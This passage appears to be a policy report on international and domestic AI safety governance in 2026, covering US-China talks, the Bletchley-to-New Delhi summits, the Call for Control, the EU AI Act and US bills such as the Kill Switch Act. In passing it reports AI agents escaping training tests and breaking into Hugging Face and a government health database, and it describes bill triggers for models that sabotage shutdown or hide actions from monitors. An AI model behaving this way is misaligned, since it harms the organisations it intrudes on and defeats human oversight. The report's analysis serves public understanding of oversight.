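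EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that two days before the leaders met again in November, the U.S. and Chinese governments had not said who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, or what should happen after an alert. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release.

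After that meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. This would go well beyond the nuclear understanding of 2024, but no written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account contains only a general pledge to keep AI under human control. The Americans have not explained whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole (Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

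The governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. Three days before it, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. The scientists in Venice had made a similar request.

### Links between the scientists and the officials

It is tempting to credit the scientists whenever a government does something they had asked for. The table rates the links.

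| Official act | What scientists or other experts had done before | Link |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese standards committee warns that AI might copy itself, seek power and try to seize control from people (September 2024) | The Beijing red lines covered copying and power-seeking six months earlier | Plausible |
| Biden and Xi agree on human control of nuclear weapons (November 2024) | The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua had run unofficial talks on military AI since 2019 | Plausible |
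| Chinese institutions form a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes (February 2025) | Yao, Xue and Fu helped to build it | Documented for the people, plausible for their dialogues with foreigners |
| China's premier proposes a world organisation for cooperation on AI (26 July 2025) | The Shanghai meeting had ended the day before | Only suggested by timing |
| Trump and Xi agree on an incident channel (September 2026) | The Venice statement had asked national authorities to respond to incidents and cooperate | Only suggested by timing |

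The standards committee's document was the first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework. Its wording is strikingly close to the Beijing statement's, but the drafters could have read about the same dangers in many English-language papers.

The Pentagon had already written human control into its nuclear policy in 2022, so any influence the talks had would have been on the Chinese government. Fu led the Chinese side of the Brookings talks when they began, and as a former vice foreign minister she was well placed to pass on what she heard. It is therefore plausible that the talks changed Xi's mind, but no Chinese official has publicly said so.

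AI safety institutes are the best-documented case in which these talks may have influenced policy. AGORA's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) lists support for such institutes among the requests made in Venice, and China had a counterpart five months later. But Britain, the United States and several other countries already had institutes, so China may simply have wanted one too.

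More immediate causes explain the incident channel better. Trump and Xi had agreed to start talks in May, and the Hugging Face break-in in July made the danger obvious. Public warnings may also have helped, since the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) says concern about catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the September agenda. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators instead thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, especially after China signed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July.

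### Whether the United States could slow down alone

The most common objection in the United States to slowing AI development is that China would keep going and take the lead. China's leaders might be in an assurance game and hold back if America did, but Washington cannot be sure of that. So it matters how much the United States would lose by slowing down if China did not.

An analysis published in December 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, concludes that the United States would lose less by slowing its AI development than most people think, because Chinese developers depend heavily on following American ones. It compares them to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to save energy. Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American models (distillation), copy techniques that have already worked, and buy training data for less than American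 companies paid a few months earlier.

The main estimate of this dependence comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. It calculates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. It then estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months is close to the average gap of seven months that Epoch AI has measured between the two countries' released models. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the American laboratories.

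A 16-fold advantage in computing power is four doublings. If each doubling adds the same amount of time to the lead, it adds a little over three months. On this rough estimate, American companies that gave up half their computing power would lose about three months of their lead. If distillation still gained China 6.5 months, the companies would keep a lead of about three months, or none if they gave up three quarters of their computing power.

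A longer wait before release would reduce the American lead even less. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. However, the delay would slow the release of new models without slowing the growth of their capabilities. It would allow more time for safety tests, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped during training and testing, before any release.

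The Trump administration takes the opposite view. Bessent argues that American laboratories must stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which hackers already use in cyberattacks. Others think Chinese developers have learned to do more with less computing power and would need little help. ChinaTalk answers that laboratories with more computing power can run more experiments and are more likely to find such improvements first, and that Chinese discoveries also spread to American companies.

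That is a reasonable answer, but the estimate of 6.5 months rests on only a few distillation experiments, and ChinaTalk acknowledges that other estimates vary a lot. The dependence may also be shrinking. Anthropic reports early evidence that new safeguards have cut how much data distillers can collect by 90 to 99 per cent, although it expects distillers to find ways around them. If the safeguards hold, China will fall further behind and the United States will have more room to slow down. But Chinese progress will also depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown would do less to slow China.

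A complete halt would be riskier than a slowdown. Chinese developers could still learn from the American models already on the market, and ChinaTalk's figures suggest they might match those models in about seven months. They would need only about 14 months even if they could learn nothing more from American companies. The United States could probably risk some delay without China's help, but a limit lasting several years would need China's agreement.

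China might refuse a limit on AI that kept it behind the United States. It has consistently rejected three-way talks on cutting nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Chinese negotiators could make the same objection about AI, and Trump's boasts about America's lead make that easier.

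## Summits and joint declarations by governments

China and the United States can bargain over AI by themselves, but every other country would also suffer if an AI system escaped control. Since 2023, governments have met at four summits and signed several joint declarations. No court can enforce these declarations, and later governments can ignore them. They may still be useful, because critics can cite them when a government breaks its commitments, and some declarations have led to lasting projects, such as a scientific report and a network of testing institutes.

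### From Bletchley to Seoul

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the EU. They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, and mentioned problems of control as one possible cause. They promised only to identify the risks together and to meet again. No later summit produced an equally strong warning signed by both the United States and China.

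A smaller group, without China, agreed on the second day that governments should take part in testing new models before release. In Seoul the following May, ministers from 27 countries and the EU described the danger more precisely, as systems that might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The United States signed, but China attended without signing.

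Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai), made voluntary commitments in Seoul. Each promised to publish the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. This is the closest any summit came to a promise to stop development. But each company set its own threshold and judged for itself whether it had crossed that threshold. According to TVC News, governments and companies expected the next summit, in Paris, to define shared thresholds.

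Some researchers already thought governments were moving too slowly. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and others complained before one of the summits that governments' first guidelines did not match how fast AI might advance. They estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concerned safety.

### Why the theme changed

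The Paris summit of February 2025 did not define the thresholds. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes a shift from safety to "action", by which the French hosts meant adopting AI. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), as published by the Canadian Prime Minister's Office, included wider access to AI, innovation, jobs and sustainability among its main priorities. It listed safety among the desirable qualities of AI, between "ethical" and "secure", but did not make preventing catastrophe a priority.

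About 60 countries and organisations signed, including China. The United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes Vice President JD Vance as saying that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". The British government thought the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. An opinion column in the Deccan Herald called it mind-boggling that Washington considered such hazy goals too onerous. Vance objected to regulation in general, though, and the statement contained hardly any.

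India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. It counted 88 countries and international organisations as supporters of the final declaration, and this time the United States, Britain and China all signed. The declaration was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI, for example by giving more countries access to computing power and training workers. The signatories treated safety mainly as a way to earn the public's trust, and relied on voluntary measures by industry. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said at the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, so it evidently did not regard the declaration as a form of global governance.

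*World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* attributes the change of theme to geopolitical competition and to strong models that anyone can download, such as China's DeepSeek-R1. These factors explain the mood in Paris better than they explain the agenda, because France had named its meeting the AI Action Summit in 2024, months before DeepSeek released R1 and before Donald Trump returned to office. The hosts' own interests are a simpler explanation. France wanted investment and had a promising developer in Mistral, and India spoke for countries that were more afraid of missing out on AI than of losing control of it. Inviting more countries also brought in more governments that had no frontier AI developers to regulate.

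At the time, leaders' warnings of catastrophe were based on forecasts. That changed in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Some leaders had returned to the subject a month earlier. WOKV (2026) reports that at the G7 summit in Evian in June, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, urged wealthy democracies to regulate advanced AI together. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an "international forum" to write the rules and said companies should not be left to handle safety alone.

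### The network of AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. These government bodies test advanced models and study how to test them better. In November 2024 ten members launched an international network of these institutes in San Francisco. The members included Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, but not China.

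Members of the network test the same AI systems and compare their results. In 2025, for example, they examined whether AI agents leaked private information, assisted fraud or could carry out hacking tasks, and repeated some of the tests in several languages. A common method matters because small differences in testing can reverse a result. If an agent succeeds at a hacking task in 20 per cent of its attempts, an institute that allows ten attempts has an 89 per cent chance of seeing at least one success, while an institute that allows one has a 20 per cent chance. The two institutes could therefore give their governments opposite reports about the same agent.

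The institutes depend on companies' goodwill, because the network cannot make a company hand over a model or delay its release. The change of theme also affected the institutes' names. In 2025 Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network then dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The testing continued, and new partners have joined in outside the network. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* records a plan, made on 12 November 2026, for the British institute and its Norwegian counterpart to share methods for testing advanced AI and knowledge of its risks.

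### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway published a joint appeal in New York, as leaders arrived for the UN General Assembly. It had 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission, whose president, Ursula von der Leyen, signed. Finland's prime minister also signed. The other countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

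The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders gave two main grounds. AI systems had recently got around safeguards during tests and broken into real computer systems, and leading scientists and executives were warning that development might outrun people's ability to manage the risks. They made three demands:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
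2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing international mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

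The second demand helps explain why Kenya and South Africa signed alongside rich countries. The leaders combined the concern about danger raised at Bletchley with the concern about access raised in New Delhi, and promised not to widen the gap between countries. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave a different reason, that the risks cross borders. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that the leaders did not openly ask for a slowdown. They also wrote of "serious risks", while the Bletchley signatories had written of catastrophic harm.

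Some of the demands fit the recent incidents poorly. A test required only before deployment would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in. The leaders also directed their demand for mandatory testing at companies, although governments normally make tests mandatory and every signatory represented a government or the EU.

According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Støre compared the proposed institution, the most ambitious part of the proposal, to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency took less than four years to set up after President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953. But states did not accept inspections of all their nuclear material until after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and the five recognised nuclear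 powers never had to. Inspectors can also weigh uranium, but there is no agreed way to measure an AI system's dangerous capabilities.

Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed, and that the leaders had not created an agency or specified any thresholds. Russia had not signed either, so none of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council had. Britain and France were probably not opposed to the idea. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said that week that he wanted one set of global principles and standards for AI, and France was about to chair a Security Council meeting on the subject.

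Critics thought the governments could already do more. Matthias Spielkamp of the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch said politicians were losing control of the companies, not of the technology. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports his argument that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the United States could act immediately by enforcing existing laws, including those against hacking. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the appeal on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but wanted every country to license AI systems before companies develop them, hold executives criminally liable for significant harm, and shut out companies that fail basic safety requirements. He also wanted a halt to recursive self-improvement.

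Restricting market access is the best of these options for the countries that signed, because they can do it without waiting for the United States or China. Companies would not want to lose customers in Germany, Spain and Canada. But the threat would have less effect on a company that mainly used a powerful model internally to build its successor, because it would depend less on sales.

### Pacing and "globalist schemes" at the United Nations

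AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in that year's General Assembly debate, up from five four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Before the debate, on 16 September, UN secretary-general António Guterres named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality, and warned against a "race to the bottom on AI safety", Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports. He welcomed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal on the day it came out.

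In his farewell address on 22 September, Guterres went further than the 22 leaders had by asking countries to "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI". His request, like the AI employees' petition of July, was not for an immediate slowdown.

Trump spoke less than an hour later. He said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for controlling AI, Boston 25 News reported. He argued mainly that the people predicting disaster from AI had also predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. The 2018 UN climate report he seemed to have in mind made no such prediction. Even if it had, a failed climate forecast would be poor evidence about AI agents that had already broken into other organisations' computers. Trump also said that America was winning the race with China, which gives his government a more practical reason to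 distrust rules written by others.

Trump objected to worldwide control but not to every international agreement, since he approved an incident channel with Xi Jinping later that week. Other leaders took positions between his and Guterres's. Stubb said that countries could compete, cooperate or slow down, and that he preferred cooperation. Macron spoke about protecting children. Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, complained that Guterres had made the subject sound like science fiction and Trump had made it sound unimportant, when the useful argument was over which mechanisms would keep powerful systems under control. His complaint about Guterres fits the warning about "killer robots" better than the request for pacing.

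The Security Council had discussed AI before, but the Center on International Cooperation describes its 23 September meeting as the first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

Yoshua Bengio was due to address the Council, along with Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face. According to Aguirre's institute, the three executives called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

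France, which held the Council's presidency, argued that AI gives more people access to expertise that they could use for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. If the Council accepted that this made frontier AI a threat to international peace, it could in principle order every UN member to act, though any permanent member could veto the order. The General Assembly cannot issue such orders. Kratsios told the meeting that international discussion of AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center says China took the opposite position, and in 2025 China's premier had proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. A general dislike of international institutions therefore can't explain why China did not join the appeal.

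### The follow-up and the Paris Call

Stubb and Støre left their appeal open to other leaders and held an online meeting about it on 28 October. Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026) reports that leaders from 31 countries took part, including Romania, which was not among the first signatories. This turnout suggests that interest was growing, though attending did not mean endorsing the appeal. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had been talking to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI. However, in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, Karadeglija (2026) found Carney's AI minister reluctant to claim a leading role in the international effort. When reporters asked, the minister pointed to domestic legislation and Canada's $150 million investment in Bengio's work on safer AI.

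On 9 November Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many by video. Some of them signed the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which cites the September appeal as part of its groundwork. dpa-AFX's *KI-Risiken* lists six signatory countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had also signed the September appeal. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but their countries are not on that list.

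Macron won the support of fewer countries than Stubb and Støre, but he persuaded companies to sign. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) names ten of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* points out that Google and Meta, which had both made commitments in Seoul, did not sign.

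The promises are also more detailed than those of September. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that signatories will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, drawing on the institute network's work, and publish the results in a shared public repository unless they are sensitive. The evaluations will cover loss of control as well as cyber, nuclear, biological and chemical misuse. Developers promised to admit qualified independent experts and to set up ways to interrupt their systems. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm, and planned confidential channels for whistleblowers.

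A public repository could make companies' models easier to compare. But Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, doubted that anyone would keep such promises without regulators to follow up on them. Though he did not object to the declaration's contents, he told Global News in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that voluntary standards had not worked before.

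### Signatures, great powers and obligations

None of these texts is legally binding, so the last column of the table gives the strongest undertaking connected with each.

| Text | Governments that signed | United States and China | Gravest danger emphasised | Strongest undertaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Both | Catastrophic harm | To study the risks together |
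| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | United States only | AI that evades human oversight | Companies' separate promise not to build models above their own risk limits |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | About 60 | China only | None comparable | To coordinate governance better |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88, including international organisations | Both | None comparable | Voluntary cooperation on access and skills |
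| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 countries and the Commission's president | Neither | AI beyond human control | None; leaders ask UN members to explore an institution |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6 countries | Neither | Loss of control; weapons of mass destruction | Companies will admit evaluators and be able to interrupt their systems |

The New Delhi declaration had the most signatories, but they committed to almost nothing on catastrophic risk. The United States and China, the two leading AI states, both signed when a text required little of them. As governments and companies made more specific demands and promises, fewer countries took part, and both dropped out. Scott Barrett found a similar trade-off in climate treaties. The table covers only six texts, and the American government changed in 2025, so the change of administration may explain the pattern as much as the content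 of the texts does.

Governments can agree on binding rules for AI. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. But the treaty concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and largely exempts national security.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to agree on enforceable prohibitions by the end of 2026, but they had not done so by early December. Among the joint declarations, the September appeal came closest. The leaders wanted verification and mentioned capability thresholds, but they attached a much weaker consequence to crossing one. If a developer built a system that could copy itself without permission, a red line would require the developer to stop, whereas the September proposal would have governments meet.

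The 22 leaders agreed to explore an institution but did not agree to negotiate a prohibition. This falls short of even the organisers' more modest goal for December, a formal step towards negotiations. The 22 could still begin talks without the great powers, but two of the organisers' example prohibitions, a ban on AI control of nuclear launches and a ban on systems that improve themselves without permission, would mainly restrain countries and companies outside the group.

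## From warnings to law, and the opposition

Governments can ignore a joint declaration, but a company that breaks a law may have to pay a fine or stop what it is doing. Since 2023 the European Union, the US government and three American states have adopted binding rules on the most capable AI systems. People who warned of extinction often claim some credit for these rules, and their opponents readily blame them. Both may exaggerate the warnings' influence, because legislators react to many things at once.

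### Four tests of influence

Suppose scientists warn in March that a food dye causes cancer, and parliament passes a law banning the dye in September. If a draft of the law already included the ban in January, the warning was not the reason it was included, even though it came before the law passed.

Wording is often better evidence than timing that a warning influenced a law. If a law limits a dye to 37 milligrams and scientists had proposed the same limit, somebody probably copied the number. Shared use of a common word, such as "safety", doesn't show that anyone copied it.

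Officials may also explain why they acted. They took part in the decisions, but politicians like to cite scientists to support things they already wanted to do.

The hardest test is working out what would have happened without the warning. If the dye had poisoned a school in June, parliament might have banned it without the scientists' help. Plans made before the warning, and laws in places it never reached, give some idea of this.

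### The European AI Act

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, few people outside the field had heard of large language models, and the proposal had no special rules for general-purpose AI. EU governments added some in December 2022, and parliamentary committees voted for stricter ones on 11 May 2023. The one-sentence statement on extinction came almost three weeks after that vote, so it cannot have caused the stricter rules.

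The pause letter of March 2023 has a better claim to have influenced the EU's AI Act. Twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the Act publicly answered the letter in April. They found parts of it alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention, and promised rules for it. But they had begun work on such rules before the letter appeared, and ChatGPT had given them an obvious reason to.

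In September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen (2023), quoted the extinction statement to the Parliament in *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*. By then the Act was already in its final negotiations. Mangin reports in *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative* that she wanted them finished quickly and that the next round was due on 2 October.

After the speech, negotiators added stricter duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires developers to test these models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and to assess and reduce the risks. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect the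 models from theft. These duties took effect in August 2025.

The European Commission's *Recital 110* reproduces an explanatory passage that uses the vocabulary of AI safety research, mentioning "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It also lists models that replicate themselves, and a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city". The G7 countries had used almost the same words in a code of conduct in October 2023, and the White House had included self-replication in a set of voluntary company commitments that July. The idea therefore reached European law through other governments' documents, and no single open letter can be credited with it.

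Scientists disagreed about the EU's AI Act. Yann LeCun joined more than 150 executives in a June 2023 letter complaining that the Parliament's version would damage European competitiveness. That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties on foundation models with codes of conduct, partly to protect developers such as Mistral. Yoshua Bengio later helped lead the drafting of the code on how companies can comply with the Act. Loss of control is one of the four risks it requires them to address. His role is the best-documented case of a scientist who signed the extinction statement shaping a binding rule. The EU would almost certainly have regulated AI without the warnings, but it might not have asked companies to plan for losing control of it.

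The EU's AI Act is still unproven against hacking by AI agents. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that hacked other organisations, and that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies.

### Biden's executive order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, five months after the extinction statement. Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government about the training, the model's security and the results of safety tests. The order covered models that might help people make weapons or might evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Much of the rest concerned discrimination, privacy and jobs, subjects on which the administration had published plans before ChatGPT existed.

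Accounts of what influenced the order vary. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had become more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI. That December, Politico reported that the research organisation RAND had played a key role in preparing the order and had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. RAND's influence is much easier to document than the signatories', because its staff were in contact with the people writing the order.

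Andrew Ng, a founder of Google's deep-learning project, thought the computing threshold was a mistake and that governments should instead regulate how people use AI, because a small model used in a hospital can be more dangerous than a large one used in a game. Supporters of the threshold answered that nobody yet knew what the largest models could do.

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It had lasted less than 15 months.

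### California and New York

California's SB 1047 came directly from people who feared that AI could cause human extinction. Scott Wiener, a state senator, introduced the bill in February 2024. Its official sponsors, the groups that back a bill and help to draft it, included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had issued the warning about extinction.

California's SB 1047 would have applied to models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of $500 million in damage. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell supported the bill, while Ng, LeCun and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it. Li argued that developers who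 feared liability for what other people did with their models would stop sharing them, which would hurt universities and small companies most.

The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He then asked Li and two other experts to study the question. Their June 2025 report recommended that companies disclose their safety practices and report accidents, and Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, to follow it.

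Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It also forbids them to punish employees who raise concerns. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation, but the law does not require it to stop any of its work. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control and could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Supporters of the extinction warnings therefore got the risk they warned about into law but gave up most of the measures they wanted, and one of their leading scientific opponents helped design the measures that were adopted instead.

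New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The assemblyman Alex Bores and the state senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it, and Hinton and Bengio backed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law, and she said it built on that law. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office will oversee them.

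Biden's order set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and SB 1047 and SB 53 later used the same number, although no natural boundary between safe and dangerous lies there. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the threshold is also in the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of July 2026. The order had been revoked 18 months earlier. Legislators evidently copy one another more than they copy scientists, so the first text in a series can matter even if a later government cancels it.

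### Bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a law on the safety of frontier AI. The table shows the main bills in early December 2026.

| Bill | Sponsors | Main requirement | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Companies must be able to slow or shut down their systems, and the government may order them to | In a House committee |
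| FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan (Democrat), Jay Obernolte (Republican) | Audits and incident reports; the commerce secretary may suspend development | Trahan is rewriting it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | No superintelligence | Not passed |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Josh Gottheimer (Democrat), Mike Lawler (Republican) | Federal guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents | Announced in September |

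WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were revising a safety bill from 2023.

The Kill Switch Act is the most developed bill dealing directly with loss of control. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train and bring in at least $500 million a year. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to cut off users, reduce a model's computing power, disable one of its abilities or turn it off, depending on how serious the danger was. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government could not shut a model down directly. The department could act if a model sabotaged a shutdown instruction or hid its actions from monitors, or if unintended conduct caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage. A company that defied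 an emergency order could face penalties of $20 million a day.

Lieu and Moran introduced their kill switch bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) gives two reasons for the bill. One is the break-in, and the other is that the Commerce Department had to use an export law to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking skills. The bill includes revenue tests and a scale of daily penalties, which would be hard to write in two days. The sponsors had probably drafted most of it before the disclosure, and the break-in gave others a reason to listen to them.

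The bill might not have covered the break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill counts an incident only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and covers only systems offered to customers. The OpenAI agents escaped from a test, and one of the models was unreleased. Lieu could fix this by rewriting two definitions.

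Rep. Josh Gottheimer has given the clearest account of responding to a warning. On 4 August, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) announced his support for the employees' petition and cited "serious warnings from the people building" AI. It also mentioned the break-ins. A month later he announced a bill on identifying and monitoring AI agents. Whatever first caught his attention, the bill fits the break-ins better than the petition, which had asked for tools to slow development.

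The FRONTIER Act would grant the strongest power of the bipartisan bills, letting the commerce secretary restrict a company's development work if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The main dispute is over preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law. As introduced, the bill would stop states from adding new duties for developers on transparency, audits and incident reports. In November Trahan proposed overriding only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may also add audits of recursive self-improvement, and may have to go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

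### Campaigns among legislators

ControlAI, which wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, tries to persuade legislators one at a time. Its staff brief them in private, and volunteers send them messages from constituents. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* reports more than 400 briefings to lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany since November 2024. More than 125 British parliamentarians support its campaign, including Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister, and Lord Browne, a former defence secretary.

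A minister cannot tell ControlAI's 125 supporters in Parliament that none of their colleagues care, but those supporters make up less than a tenth of the two houses. The statement they support repeats the words of the 2023 extinction statement, so the scientists' warning plainly reached them. It asks the government to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful models, which Labour made in its June 2024 manifesto, before the briefings began. ControlAI can claim to have kept attention on that promise but not to have caused it, and its own account lists supporters and meetings rather than laws.

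In September 2026, five American state legislators who had sponsored the frontier AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois asked the leading laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" at once. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), by Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, proposed that the companies negotiate the framework among themselves and let outsiders verify it. The legislators admitted that AI was advancing faster than governments could act.

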